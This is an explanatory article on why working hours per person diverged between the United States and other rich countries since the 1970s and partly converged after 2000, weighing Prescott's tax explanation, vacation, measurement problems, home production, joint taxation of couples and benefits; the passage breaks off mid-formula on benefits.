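# Why working hours diverged between rich countries, and what that implies for work as AI raises productivity

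## How working hours are measured and when the gap opened

In the early 1970s, Western Europeans and Americans did about the same amount of paid work. By the mid-1990s Americans did much more, and economists were puzzled by the difference. Edward Prescott made the puzzle famous in 2004 with a paper that attributed nearly all of the difference to taxes. Other economists have blamed benefits for people without jobs, unions and working-time laws, or a European taste for leisure. Another explanation builds on the idea that people value a day off more when friends and family have the same day off. The gap has narrowed since about 2000, and a good explanation has to account for that too.

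When workers produce more per hour, a country can take the gain as more goods or more free time. Rich countries with much the same technology have divided it very differently. If artificial intelligence (AI) raises productivity, the reasons for those differences bear on whether people will work less, and in which countries.

### Hours per person and its parts

Economists mostly compare countries by hours per person, which is total paid hours worked in a year divided by the working-age population, usually everyone aged 15 to 64. That population includes people without jobs, so students, the unemployed, early retirees and parents at home all lower the figure. Hours per worker, the more familiar statistic, leaves them out, and the choice of measure can change how countries rank. A country where half of working-age people work 2,000 hours a year and half have no job has the same hours per person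 as a country where everyone works 1,000 hours, but twice the hours per worker.

Working hours include only paid work. Cooking, cleaning and child care at home, which economists call home production, count as time off.

Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs-Schündeln (2016), in *Hours Worked in Europe and the US*, split hours per person into three factors:

H = e × w × h

Here e is the employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job; w is the number of weeks a year an employed person works, after vacations and public holidays; and h is the hours worked in such a week. The employment rate is the extensive margin of work, and hours per worker, w times h, is the intensive margin. The equation is an accounting identity, true by definition, so it can't be used to determine what caused any of the three numbers.

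*Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe* (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2006) gives figures for the early 2000s. About 72 percent of working-age Americans had a job, and those with jobs worked 39.4 hours a week for 46.2 weeks a year, which comes to roughly 1,307 hours a year per working-age person. In France, 64 percent had a job and worked 36.2 hours a week for 40.5 weeks, or roughly 934 hours per working-age person. Each of the three French figures is only moderately lower than the American one, but together they make the French total 29 percent lower.

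To measure how much each factor contributes, economists take logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The log changes in employment, weeks and weekly hours then add up to the log change in hours per person. The unit is the log point, which for small changes is close to 1 percent.

### The gap from the 1970s to the 2010s

Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, compared working hours in the United States and twenty other rich countries from 1970 to 2019. With American hours per person set at 100 in each decade, the average for the other countries was 99 in the 1970s, 85 in the 1990s and 92 in the 2010s. The table gives their figures for nine of the countries, with the change relative to the United States split between employment and hours per worker.

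| | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s | Employment, 1970s to 1990s (log points) | Hours per worker, 1970s to 1990s | Employment, 1990s to 2010s | Hours per worker, 1990s to 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 127 | 76 | 83 | −34 | −17 | +15 | −6 |
| France | 95 | 72 | 77 | −13 | −14 | +8 | −3 |
| Italy | 84 | 72 | 79 | −14 | −2 | +14 | −4 |
| Spain | 95 | 65 | 80 | −27 | −11 | +21 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 75 | 72 | 86 | +8 | −13 | +19 | 0 |
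| Sweden | 100 | 89 | 99 | −14 | +3 | +7 | +4 |
| United Kingdom | 102 | 91 | 99 | −7 | −5 | +9 | −1 |
| Canada | 92 | 91 | 101 | +3 | −3 | +11 | −2 |
| Japan | 118 | 106 | 114 | −5 | −6 | +14 | −6 |
| Average of all twenty | 99 | 85 | 92 | −8 | −7 | +11 | −2 |

In the 1970s, Europeans on average worked about the same hours as Americans, but hours varied widely between countries. Swedes and Britons worked about as much as Americans, and this was roughly true of the French and Spanish. The Dutch already worked a quarter less than Americans, and the Germans apparently a quarter more, though the German figure is somewhat suspect for reasons discussed below.

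The averages also count New Zealand as heavily as Germany, which overstates the recent narrowing. The average for the sixteen European countries in the sample fell from about 98 to 82, then rose to 88, reversing a little over a third of the decline. Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand went from an average of 96 in the 1990s to 107 in the 2010s and now work more than Americans do. France lags the other big economies, with its gap narrowing from 28 points to 23.

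American hours per person rose until the early 2000s, while between 1970 and 1996 hours fell in every other member of the G7 group of large rich economies except Canada. Both changes lowered hours in those countries relative to the United States. Since the early 2000s, American hours per person have declined, while hours in the other six G7 countries have risen, modestly in Canada, France and Germany and more strongly in Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Economists had studied the American decline at length but, according to Birinci and colleagues, nobody had systematically analyzed the rise elsewhere.

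When the gap opened, employment and hours per worker contributed about equally, 8 and 7 log points on average, but the split varied by country. Nearly all of the relative fall came from hours per worker in Denmark, and all of it came from employment in Sweden. The Dutch employment rate rose relative to the American rate while Dutch workers' hours dropped, so the total barely changed.

The narrowing of the gap, unlike its opening, came entirely from employment, which reduced the gap by 11 log points while hours per worker widened it by 2. The employment rate rose relative to the American one in all of the twenty countries except Greece. Birinci and colleagues argue that the American side of this change came mainly from the growth of public health benefits for people without jobs.

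The pattern holds for men and women but is stronger for women. Women's employment grew faster in the United States than elsewhere up to the 1990s. From the late 1990s to the late 2010s, the United States was the only country in the sample where women's employment rate fell.

Birinci and colleagues follow Prescott in dividing the hours of workers of every age by the population aged 15 to 64, which could distort these results. For example, a 70-year-old shopkeeper's hours are included even though the shopkeeper isn't counted in the population. When they recalculated using the same age group for both hours and population, including 15 to 54 and 25 to 64, the results were generally much the same. This also makes it unlikely that aging, longer schooling or later retirement explains the convergence.

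### Vacations, weekly hours and jobs

A split into two margins doesn't distinguish long vacations from short workweeks. Alesina and colleagues separated them for the three largest economies of continental Europe. In their table below, hours per person are weekly averages over all 52 weeks, and the percentage in brackets is the share of the gap with the United States that each factor explains.

| | Hours per person per week | Employment rate | Weeks worked per year | Hours per working week |
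|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1 | 72% | 46.2 | 39.4 |
| France | 18.0 | 64% (36%) | 40.5 (39%) | 36.2 (25%) |
| Germany | 18.7 | 66% (31%) | 40.6 (44%) | 36.5 (26%) |
| Italy | 16.7 | 57% (59%) | 41.0 (29%) | 37.4 (13%) |

In all three countries, weeks explain more of the gap than weekly hours do. In France and Germany they are the largest single factor. Italy's gap is mostly about jobs, and the paper's data on labor force participation suggest that this means jobs for women above all. (The opening paragraph of the paper has Europeans working "almost 50 percent less" than Americans. Its own table implies 26 to 34 percent less for these three countries.)

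Europeans work fewer weeks a year than Americans mostly because they have more vacation and public holidays. Full-time employees get 7.8 weeks a year in Germany, 7.9 in Italy and 7.0 in France, against 3.9 in the United States. In Sweden, full-time employees work only 36 weeks a year, and sickness and maternity leave account for 3.7 of the weeks they don't work, compared with just under one week in the United States. The shorter European working week partly reflects growth in part-time jobs. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, the share of workers in part-time jobs rose from 5.9 to 9.6 percent in France and from 10.1 to 12.6 percent in Germany.

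Bick and colleagues extended this kind of breakdown to 18 European countries for 2005 to 2007. Hours per person were 16 to 19 percent below the American level in every region of Europe. Fewer weeks at work explained a third to a half of each region's gap, and the causes of the rest varied by region. Scandinavians were more likely to have a job than Americans, but their working weeks were so short that weekly hours accounted for three quarters of their gap. In Western Europe weekly hours accounted for about 40 percent. Southern and Eastern Europeans with jobs worked longer weeks than Americans did, but low employment reduced their hours per person.

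In every country people with more education are more likely to have a job, and a smaller share of Europeans than Americans were highly educated. This difference explains another third to a half of the gap, almost entirely through its effect on employment.

Bick and colleagues find that, across 18 countries, the number of weeks people work has essentially no correlation with either the employment rate or weekly hours. If workers chose the length of their vacations the way they might choose overtime, we would expect some correlation, because most things that make people want to work less should also shorten their week. Bick and colleagues take the lack of correlation as a sign that vacations may be largely fixed before individuals have a say. The evidence is only suggestive, because a correlation across 18 countries can hide a lot.

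### Why the official figures compare levels badly

Most of this research relies on statistics from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD's definitions page, *Hours worked*, recommends its data on annual hours per worker for following trends but calls them "unsuitable for comparisons of the level of average annual hours of work", because countries measure hours in different ways.

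One way to measure working hours is a labor force survey, in which interviewers ask members of a household how many hours they worked in a particular week, the reference week. The answer depends on which week it is. The main American survey always uses the week containing the 12th of the month, so it misses Memorial Day, the Fourth of July and Thanksgiving. Until 2002 the French survey covered only weeks 9 to 14 of the year, roughly March. By 2006 it covered every week, and Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours that year were 3.1 hours higher in the old reference weeks than over the whole year.

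People also underreport their vacations, even in surveys that run all year. European respondents' answers imply 3.3 weeks of vacation and public holidays a year, while outside records of entitlements and holidays give 6.8. For the United States the figures are 1.4 and 3.5. The discrepancy is largest in Germany, at 5.5 weeks. Unused leave explains little of it, since Germans leave only about 3 of 31 days untaken. The German statistical office has some evidence that people dislike answering questions about a week they spent on vacation, either because they are too busy just after returning or because they feel that week misrepresents how hard they work.

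Bick and colleagues corrected for both problems in two steps. When someone had worked less than usual because of a vacation or holiday, they used the person's usual hours instead, which gives the length of a normal working week. They then multiplied this by the number of normal weeks, calculated as 52 minus the vacation and holiday weeks in outside records. A weakness of this method is that it assumes people take the leave on record.

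The other approach is used in the national accounts, from which governments calculate GDP. Each statistical office combines employer surveys, tax and social security records, censuses and household surveys in its own way. The German estimate draws on some 60 additional data sets. The main American employer survey counts hours per job instead of per person, which understates the hours of anyone with two jobs. Until 2005 it also left out managers and many other salaried staff, whose hours statisticians had to extrapolate from 1978 data.

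In 2005 to 2007, Europeans worked 19 percent fewer hours per person than Americans according to the corrected surveys, and 7 percent fewer according to the national accounts. About two thirds of this difference comes from the American figure, which is 1,397 hours a year in the surveys and 1,277 in the accounts. Depending on the method, Italians work 30 percent or 8 percent less than Americans, and the Swiss work 5 percent less or 9 percent more.

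Revisions to the data also change the measured gap. Using the method and data releases of an earlier study, Bick and colleagues got a gap of 17.6 percent for 2003. With the same method and the 2016 releases, they got 11.0 percent. An economist who explained the whole gap in 2008 may therefore have explained about one and a half times the gap in the revised data.

It is still unclear which source is better, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge, but the larger gap has some independent support. In *International productivity gaps*, Ward, Zinni and Marianna (2018) examined how OECD members adjust their hours data and urged those that make few adjustments to correct for errors in what people report. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* draws on that work and reports that estimates based on survey answers with little adjustment are systematically too high. When the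 OECD compares productivity levels, it therefore uses its own estimates for ten countries, including the United Kingdom, Sweden, Portugal and Greece. The United States is not among the ten, so lower hours for those countries would widen their gap with it. The OECD treats its estimates as a stopgap because they also assume that workers take all their leave.

Trends in working hours are more reliable than levels, because surveys and national accounts mostly agree on how hours have changed within each country. So the broad pattern that Birinci and colleagues describe, a gap that opened by the 1990s and had half closed by the 2010s, is more reliable than any single figure in their table. Their figure of 127 for Germany in the 1970s compares levels using old data, and it is hard to reconcile with Alesina and colleagues' finding that hours per worker in Germany and the United States were about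 equal until the late 1960s. The large fall in German hours is well established, but its exact size is uncertain.

The table below shows the OECD series up to 2024, as compiled in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) by JILPT, Japan's labor policy institute. The figures are hours per worker, so they leave out differences in how many people work. The last column is the most reliable.

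| | 1985 | 2000 | 2024 | Change, 1985 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 | −5% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 | −20% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 | −10% |
| Italy | 1,859 | 1,828 | 1,709 | −8% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,512 | −6% |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,617 | −23% |

The American working year did not shorten between 1985 and 2000, but it has shortened by 84 hours since. The French working year has shortened by 51 hours since 2000, so by this measure the gap between the two countries is no longer widening, though the gap between Germany and the United States still is.

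Employment has moved in the opposite direction. The average employment rate across the 38 OECD countries was 72.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, a historic high according to the OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026). The American rate was 71.8 percent, unchanged over the year, according to the OECD's country note. The OECD average includes poorer members such as Mexico and Colombia, so this comparison differs from the one with the twenty rich countries above. Still, the United States no longer stands out for the share of its people who work.

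Germany is the clearest example of the gap that remains. In 2022, according to iwd, the information service of the German Economic Institute, 77 percent of working-age Germans had a job, well above the OECD average of 69 percent. Each worker averaged 1,341 hours, which comes to 1,031 hours per working-age person. Any remaining gap between German and American hours comes from the number of hours each worker works in a year.

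### How pay changes hours

Most explanations for the gap rest on claims about how people respond to changes in hourly pay. Economists split this response into two effects. When hourly pay rises, time off costs more in lost earnings, which encourages people to work more (the substitution effect). Higher pay also makes people richer, so they can afford more time off (the income effect). These effects oppose each other, so economists cannot tell from theory alone whether a raise makes people work more.

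Suppose a woman takes home $20 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year, earning $36,000, and her take-home pay then rises by 10 percent, to $22 an hour. If the substitution effect alone would add 54 hours to her year and the income effect alone would remove 36, she works 18 hours more, an increase of 1 percent. Her labor supply elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1 percent rise in take-home pay per hour, is 1 divided by 10, or 0.1. If the income effect instead removed 90 hours, she would work 36 hours less, a drop of 2 percent, and her elasticity would be −0.2. She would still earn almost 8 percent more than before.

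The model in Birinci and colleagues shows what decides the sign. For a single person with a job, and leaving aside benefits and the way tax rates climb with income, the elasticity of hours is

(1 − γs) / (1/ε + γs)

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer, s is the share of the person's spending that comes out of take-home pay, and ε measures how readily the person shifts hours. When γ times s equals 1, the two effects cancel and a raise leaves hours alone. Below 1 a raise lengthens hours, and above 1 it shortens them. Someone who lives partly on other income has a smaller s, so a raise makes less difference to how rich they are and the substitution effect counts for more. Money that does not come from work, such as dividends or an inheritance, brings no substitution effect at all. It only reduces hours.

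Deciding whether to work at all is different from deciding how many hours to work. A higher wage offer doesn't make a single person without a job any richer until they take the job, so it only gives them more reason to work. In a couple, one partner's raise has an income effect on the other, who has less need to work.

Birinci and colleagues estimate separate elasticities for hours and employment. The median elasticity of hours among people who have jobs is 0.06, so a 10 percent raise would add about 11 hours to an 1,800-hour year. People with low wages, short hours and high benefits respond more strongly. The elasticity of employment is 0.32, so the same raise would increase the number of people with jobs by about 3 percent.

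## Taxes on work

A tax on work cuts workers' take-home pay, so economists can use labor supply elasticities to estimate how much of the gap in hours taxes explain. But while a pay cut leaves workers poorer, a government spends the tax it collects, much of it on the people who paid, and that spending affects how far hours fall.

### How a tax changes the choice between work and time off

Income tax and social security contributions come out of pay, while sales and value-added taxes raise the prices of what workers buy. The tax wedge combines them. It is the share of what an extra hour of work costs an employer that taxes take before the worker can spend it. Velasquez and Vtyurina (2019), in *How Does Taxation Affect Hours Worked in EU New Member States?*, calculate it from

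1 − t = (1 − a) / (1 + b)

where t is the wedge, a is the tax rate on labor income and b is the tax rate on consumption. In the Central and Eastern European countries they study, labor taxes are around 30 percent and consumption taxes around 20 percent. For each dollar an employer spends, the worker can buy 0.70 / 1.20, or 58 cents' worth of goods, so the wedge is 42 percent.

Now suppose a person has 100 hours a week to divide between paid work and everything else. Let l be the share of those hours spent working, w the hourly wage before tax and c consumption. Prescott measured the person's well-being as log(c) + α log(1 − l), where α is the weight on time off. An extra hour of work buys (1 − t)w of goods, and each extra unit of goods is worth 1/c. The hour also uses up time off, which is worth α/(1 − l). A person who is choosing freely adds hours until the two are equal:

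(1 − t)w / c = α / (1 − l)

The effect of the tax now depends on how the government spends the revenue. If the spending doesn't benefit workers, their consumption is just their take-home pay, (1 − t)wl. Substituting this into the equation cancels (1 − t)w and leaves l = 1/(1 + α). The tax then doesn't change hours worked, because with this measure of well-being the substitution and income effects cancel exactly.

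Suppose instead that the government hands the revenue back in equal payments to everyone. The average person gets back what they paid, so consumption is wl, and the equation gives

l = (1 − t) / (1 − t + α)

If the government returns the revenue as benefits, hours fall as the tax rises. Someone who pays $20,000 in tax and receives $20,000 in benefits is no poorer than before, so there is no income effect. The substitution effect remains, because the benefits don't depend on how much that person works and an extra hour still earns only the taxed wage. With Prescott's value of 1.54 for α, people work 28 hours a week when the wedge is 40 percent and 21 hours when it is 59 percent. If the government wastes the revenue, they work 39 hours at either rate.

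Real governments fall somewhere in between. Alesina and colleagues handle this by asking what fraction of the revenue is worth as much to people as cash. If the fraction is zero, hours respond to a tax with the ordinary labor supply elasticity. If it is one, as Prescott assumed, they respond with the elasticity for the substitution effect alone, called the compensated or Hicksian elasticity.

The kind of government spending also matters. Subsidized child care for working parents, for example, makes work more attractive. According to Velasquez and Vtyurina, Richard Rogerson argued in 2007 that government investment in nonmarket activities offsets some of the discouraging effect of taxes.

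### Prescott's claim and the elasticity it needs

Prescott attributed "virtually all of the large differences" between American hours and those in Germany and France to the countries' tax systems (quoted in Alesina et al.). He used the equation above, extended to include investment, and his numbers imply a labor supply elasticity of 0.77.

He derived that elasticity from his formula for well-being rather than estimating it from data on how people respond to taxes. Under that formula, the elasticity is approximately 1 − l, the share of available time that people don't work. People work about a quarter of their available time, so the elasticity must be 0.75 or 0.8. Alesina and colleagues object that this choice of formula "essentially drives his calibration", because a single parameter, α, sets both how much people work and how strongly they react to taxes.

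In the early 2000s Americans worked 25.13 hours a week per working-age person and the French worked 17.95, a gap of 33.6 log points. Prescott's tax rates for 1993 to 1996, as reproduced in Lars Ljungqvist's published comment on Alesina and colleagues, are 40 percent for the United States and 59 percent for France. Americans therefore kept 60 cents of an extra dollar and the French 41 cents, a difference of 38.1 log points. If taxes explain the whole gap in hours, the elasticity must be 33.6/38.1, or 0.88. Alesina and colleagues did a similar calculation for the average of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, with their own tax rates, and got 0.92.

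Added together, the elasticities for hours and employment from Birinci and colleagues come to 0.38. The table applies them to the French gap.

| | Gap between the US and France (log points) | Elasticity | Gap that taxes would cause (log points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 12 | 0.32 | 12 | nearly all |
| Hours per worker | 21 | 0.06 | 2 | 11% |
| Hours per person | 34 | 0.38 | 14 | 43% |

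On these numbers, higher taxes could explain the lower French employment rate, but very little of the longer vacations and shorter weeks. If taxes were the only difference between the two countries, the French would work almost 22 hours a week per person instead of 18.

The match for employment looks better than it is, because the estimates are imprecise. Birinci and colleagues compared hours and tax rates across countries and years, allowing for fixed differences between countries. If the true elasticity were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as theirs 62 percent of the time for hours per worker, 10 percent for employment and 4 percent for total hours. The governments in their data also spent the revenue from these taxes, so the estimates probably already include some of the effect of transfers, and we can't simply scale them up on the grounds that transfers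 enlarge the response.

The required elasticity also depends on which hours data we believe. Revisions reduced the measured gap in hours for 2003, and a reduction that large lowers the required elasticity by about two fifths.

Explaining how the gap opened is harder than explaining its size in one year, because French and German taxes were already well above American ones in the early 1970s, when people in all three countries worked similar hours. The figures below come from Ljungqvist, who separated the effect of taxes in Prescott's model from the effects of everything else that changed.

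| | Tax rate, 1970–74 | Tax rate, 1993–96 | Actual change in hours per person | Change in Prescott's model | Change in the model from taxes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 40% | +10.2% | −6.8% | 0% |
| Germany | 52% | 59% | −21.5% | −20.7% | −12.6% |
| France | 49% | 59% | −28.3% | −23.2% | −15.4% |

The model predicts the fall in working hours well for Germany and fairly well for France, but more than a third of the predicted fall comes from a rise in the share of output that people consume, not from taxes. That share rose from 66 to 74 percent in both countries, and in the model, people who consume more relative to what they produce want more time off. This also explains why the French and Germans worked as much as Americans in the early 1970s despite higher taxes, since they consumed a smaller share of their output then.

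The model's result for the United States is a bigger problem. American hours fall by 6.8 percent in the model, but they actually rose by 10.2 percent. Relative to American hours, French hours fell by 35 percent and German hours by 29 percent, compared with 18 and 15 percent in the model. So Prescott's model explains most of the fall in European hours but only about half of the widening of the gap with the United States, even with its high elasticity.

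The timing also fits poorly with the tax explanation. Alesina and colleagues point out that European hours fell more or less continuously from the mid-1970s, but nearly all the tax increases outside Italy came before the late 1980s.

### Small responses among individuals, large ones across countries

Most estimates of men's labor supply elasticities from data on individuals are small. In the estimates that Alesina and colleagues collected, the typical ordinary elasticity for men is about zero. Estimates of the substitution effect alone mostly lie between −0.16 and 0.24, and Alesina and colleagues consider 0.18 a sensible benchmark. For women the median ordinary elasticity is about 1, mostly because women's decisions about whether to work at all respond strongly to pay.

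Alesina and colleagues conclude that taxes can explain at most half of the gap for men and potentially all of it for married women. The figure for men is too high. They convert men's response to take-home pay, 0.18, into a response to the tax rate, which is 0.36 when the rate is 50 percent. They then compare 0.36 with Prescott's 0.77, which is a response to take-home pay. The comparable figure is 0.18, less than a quarter of Prescott's.

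There is also direct evidence against Prescott's formula, which implies that a 10 percent rise in income from sources other than work cuts hours by 7.7 percent. Alesina and colleagues cite a study of modest lottery prizes that implies a cut of about 1.1 percent, and a study of inheritances that implies 0.3 percent. Lottery wins and inheritances are good tests because they arrive largely by chance.

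Defenders of a high elasticity reply that accurate data on individuals can still understate how much a whole country's hours respond to taxes, because most jobs come with fixed hours. Among people who can work either 40 hours a week or not at all, some would accept lower pay than others. If a tax cuts take-home pay from $20 to $18 an hour, those who would work for $20 but not for $18 stop working, and no one else changes their hours. An economist who studied only the people still in work would find no response, although total hours had fallen, possibly by a lot.

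According to Ljungqvist, Prescott's elasticity rests on a theory Rogerson published in 1988, in which households in effect draw lots to decide who works, and insurance supports the ones who don't. The economy as a whole then responds strongly to taxes even though no single household would. Ljungqvist doubts that this describes real families, who have no such insurance. A couple with two earners may not react to a tax increase at all unless it is large enough for one of them to give up a job.

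*Micro and Macro Elasticities in a Life Cycle Model With Taxes* (Rogerson and Wallenius, 2007) presents a version without lotteries. In its model, people choose when in life to work and how many hours to work at each age. Productivity rises with age and later declines, and very short working days produce little because getting set up takes time. People therefore work substantial hours for a stretch of their lives and then stop, rather than winding down gradually to zero.

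This means that two separate comparisons decide how much someone works over a lifetime. While employed, they compare the pay from one more hour with the loss of an hour off. When deciding whether to retire, they compare the pay from a whole working day with the loss of the whole day. A tax with transfers reduces the reward in both cases. But the usual estimates from individual data follow workers in the middle of their careers and so pick up only the response of their hours. When Rogerson and Wallenius varied the elasticity that such a study would find from 0.05 to more than 1.25, the elasticity for the whole economy stayed between 2.25 and 3.0. (These elasticities are of a kind that runs higher than the one in the French example, so they can't be compared directly with 0.88.)

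The model fits some of the facts. It predicts that high taxes reduce both employment and hours per worker, with the difference in employment concentrated among the young and the old. As predicted, people aged 55 to 64 are much less likely to be in the labor force in France and Italy than in the United States. But Alesina and colleagues attribute this to generous pensions and early retirement, which a tax rate alone would not capture. The model explains little about vacations, which are the largest part of the French and German gaps and which workers mostly do not choose for themselves.

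Chetty, Guren and colleagues (2011), in *Does Indivisible Labor Explain the Difference Between Micro and Macro Elasticities?*, tested this line of argument. They simulated policy changes in a later version of Rogerson and Wallenius's model and compared the results with studies of actual policy changes. They also pooled the existing estimates from individual data. They found that evidence from individuals and from whole economies agreed on how people respond to permanent differences in pay, which is the relevant response for comparing countries with different taxes. The two kinds of evidence disagreed on the Frisch elasticity, which measures how far people shift work toward times when pay is temporarily high. That elasticity matters a great deal for explaining booms and recessions but much less for explaining why the French consistently work less than Americans.

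Estimates of how much people shift their hours in response to wages may be too low because they ignore learning on the job. Keane's *Income Taxation in a Life Cycle Model with Human Capital* includes it. An hour of work brings a 25-year-old the wage plus higher wages later, while it brings a 55-year-old little more than the wage. Wages therefore rise much more over a career than the total reward for working, so an economist who compares hours with wages alone will underestimate how much people respond to pay. Keane finds that even small returns to experience bias the usual estimates heavily toward zero. In his model, permanent tax changes can also have larger effects than temporary ones, contrary to the usual view.

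These replies make an elasticity near zero for the whole population hard to defend, but they don't establish one of 0.88. The estimate of 0.38 from Birinci and colleagues covers whole economies and includes employment, so it already addresses the main objection to data on individuals. They also cite a 2018 study by Attanasio and three coauthors with median elasticities of 0.18 for hours and 0.54 for employment. That study covers only women, but if everyone responded that strongly, taxes would explain about four fifths of the French gap.

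### Taxes and hours in more countries

Prescott studied the G7 countries. Ohanian, Raffo and Rogerson (2008), in *Long-term changes in labor supply and taxes*, applied the same kind of equation to a larger group of OECD countries from 1956 to 2004. They used each country's taxes, consumption and output to calculate the hours the equation implied, then compared them with actual hours.

*Higher Tax Rates Reduce Working Hours In OECD Countries* (2007), an NBER summary of the working paper by Ohanian and colleagues, gives the main results for 21 countries. Hours fell by about 40 percent in Germany over the period but ended up roughly where they had started in the United States. The model explained most of the average fall in hours when it included taxes and virtually none when it left them out. In some countries and periods, though, hours fell by much more or much less than the model with taxes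 predicted. Ohanian and colleagues also found that unions, job protection and unemployment benefits explained little more once they had accounted for taxes, whereas Alesina and colleagues found that the effect of taxes faded once they accounted for unions and job protection.

This is good evidence that hours and taxes moved together over half a century. It is weaker evidence about how strongly people respond to taxes, because the strength of the response was built into the equation, not estimated from the data. Alesina and colleagues did estimate it from data. Across countries in 1995, each extra percentage point of tax was associated with 5.4 fewer hours a year per person, but when they followed the same countries from 1960 to 1995, the figure was only 1.9. High-tax and low-tax countries differ in many other ways, and comparing each country with its own past removes the differences that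 don't change over time.

The newer members of the European Union provide a separate test because their hours and taxes were not part of the original debate. Velasquez and Vtyurina studied eleven of them from 1995 to 2017. In Bulgaria, Latvia and Lithuania, where hours rose most, tax changes accounted for close to half of the increase up to 2013. After 2013 their model no longer tracked the change in hours. After accounting for trade, regulation, social benefits, remittances and migration, they estimated an elasticity of about 0.5. At that elasticity, taxes would explain 57 percent of the gap in hours between France and the United States, but they explained only about 21 percent of the variation in hours among the eleven countries.

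They also found that higher social security contributions were associated with lower employment but had no clear effect on hours per worker. Higher income and consumption taxes were associated with shorter hours but had no clear effect on employment. Combining all taxes into a single wedge, as Prescott did, hides this difference.

### Work at home

The equation counts home production as time off, but home production is untaxed work, so a tax on paid work encourages people to do things themselves instead of paying others to do them.

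Suppose a cleaner charges $20, before sales tax, for a job that would take the customer an hour. To pay for it, the customer has to do work that costs an employer $33 if the tax wedge is 40 percent, or $49 if it is 59 percent. Someone whose time costs an employer $40 an hour is better off hiring the cleaner under the lower tax, but cleaning the house themselves under the higher one. Both the customer and the cleaner then do less paid work. Hours of paid work can therefore respond strongly to taxes even if people don't much want more leisure.

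Fang and Yang, in *Tax, transfer programs explain why Western Europeans work less than Americans*, compared the United States with Austria, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Europeans did less paid work but more unpaid work at home, and their combined hours were only 2 percent lower than the Americans'. By this measure, most of the European advantage in free time disappears. Home hours were longer in countries with higher social security taxes, but the correlation of 0.88 is based on only a handful of countries.

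Fang and Yang then built a model in which people choose paid work, home production and spending over their lives. Consumption, income and social security taxes together accounted for about 45 percent of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States. Lower productivity in European businesses accounted for about a third, because it makes bought goods and services more expensive compared with homemade ones. Social security and income taxes mattered most around retirement age, while productivity and consumption taxes mattered more for people aged 25 to 59. The 45 percent is close to the 43 percent in the French example, although the methods are quite different.

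Alesina and colleagues also looked at time diaries and found little sign that Europeans do more unpaid work at home. In their data, Americans spend 1.5 hours a week less than the French on preparing food and cleaning up, but 2.4 hours more on child care and 0.9 hours more on housework. Americans spend 16.2 hours a week on the three activities combined, more than people in France, Germany, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom and slightly less than Austrians.

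Part of the disagreement is about what counts as work. Fang and Yang include shopping, gardening, pet care and repairs in work at home, and commuting in paid work. The child care that raises the American total in Alesina and colleagues' data is also partly a pleasure, as they acknowledge. The diaries have problems too, since France collected its data only in February, when few people are away. Some of the difference in paid hours is probably cooking and cleaning that Americans pay others to do. But Europeans' extra weeks of vacation are hard to explain this way, since few people take vacations to do housework.

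Counting home production doesn't weaken the tax explanation for the divergence in hours. In 2011, McDaniel added home production to a model of taxes and hours, along with productivity growth that differed between sectors, and Velasquez and Vtyurina report that the earlier findings on taxes held up.

### How couples pay tax

Using a single tax rate per country also leaves out the effect of marriage. Because tax rates rise with income, the rate a married person faces depends on whether the government taxes spouses separately or on their combined earnings.

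The difference between taxing spouses separately and jointly can be illustrated with the tax formula in Birinci and colleagues. Suppose take-home pay rises by 0.82 percent for each 1 percent rise in earnings, and someone who earns $60,000 pays 20 percent in tax. A man with that income keeps $48,000, and his wife is considering a job that pays $30,000. If the government taxes her separately, she pays 9 percent and the household gains $27,200. If it applies the same schedule to their combined income of $90,000, they keep $66,900, so her job adds only $18,900. Her effective tax rate is then 37 percent, because her first dollar is taxed at the rate that applied to his last. Some countries, including Germany, split a couple's income equally and tax each half separately. That lowers the couple's total bill, but she still faces a rate of 29 percent.

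When one partner gets a raise, the household becomes richer and, under joint taxation, the other partner's tax rate goes up. In the model of Birinci and colleagues, both effects lead the other partner to work less. A second earner who brings in a small share of the household's income responds more strongly to a change in take-home pay, because the change makes little difference to how rich the household is.

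Studies find fairly consistently that women respond more to taxes than men do. Velasquez and Vtyurina found that in the newer EU members, the response of employment to social security contributions was 7 percent larger for women than for men. They also cite a 2009 study by Causa, which found that high marginal tax rates discouraged women in OECD countries from working longer hours and had almost no effect on men.

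This complicates the comparison with the United States, which also taxes couples jointly. The OECD tax rates that Alesina and colleagues used to compare countries are for a single person without dependents who earns the average manufacturing wage. For a married woman deciding whether to take a job, those rates understate the American tax and can overstate the difference from a European country that taxes her separately. Where European countries also tax couples jointly, their higher rates fall on the people who respond most to taxes. Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln (2018) argued, in Birinci and colleagues' summary, that explaining why hours differ across countries requires modeling how couples decide together and representing the tax system in more detail than a single rate.

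## Benefits for people without jobs, and why the gap has narrowed

Like taxes, benefits for people without jobs reduce the financial gain from working. They could be an important reason the gap in hours has narrowed, because the narrowing came entirely from changes in employment. Birinci and colleagues conclude that the growth of public health insurance for Americans without jobs explains most of the fall in American hours since about 2000. But most studies of people who gained or lost that insurance have found much smaller effects on employment than this conclusion requires.

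### The choice between a job and benefits

Suppose a job pays $30,000 a year after tax, and a person who turns it down receives $12,000 in benefits. If the benefits stop when they start work, the job makes them $18,000 better off. The replacement rate, which is benefits without a job as a share of what the person could earn with one, is 40 percent.

Unlike a raise, an increase in these benefits discourages work through both the income effect and the substitution effect, because people can better afford to go without a job and would lose more in benefits by taking one.

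Most benefits shrink gradually as earnings rise. Birinci and colleagues summarize the whole American system with the formula

b = B × exp(−k × E / B)

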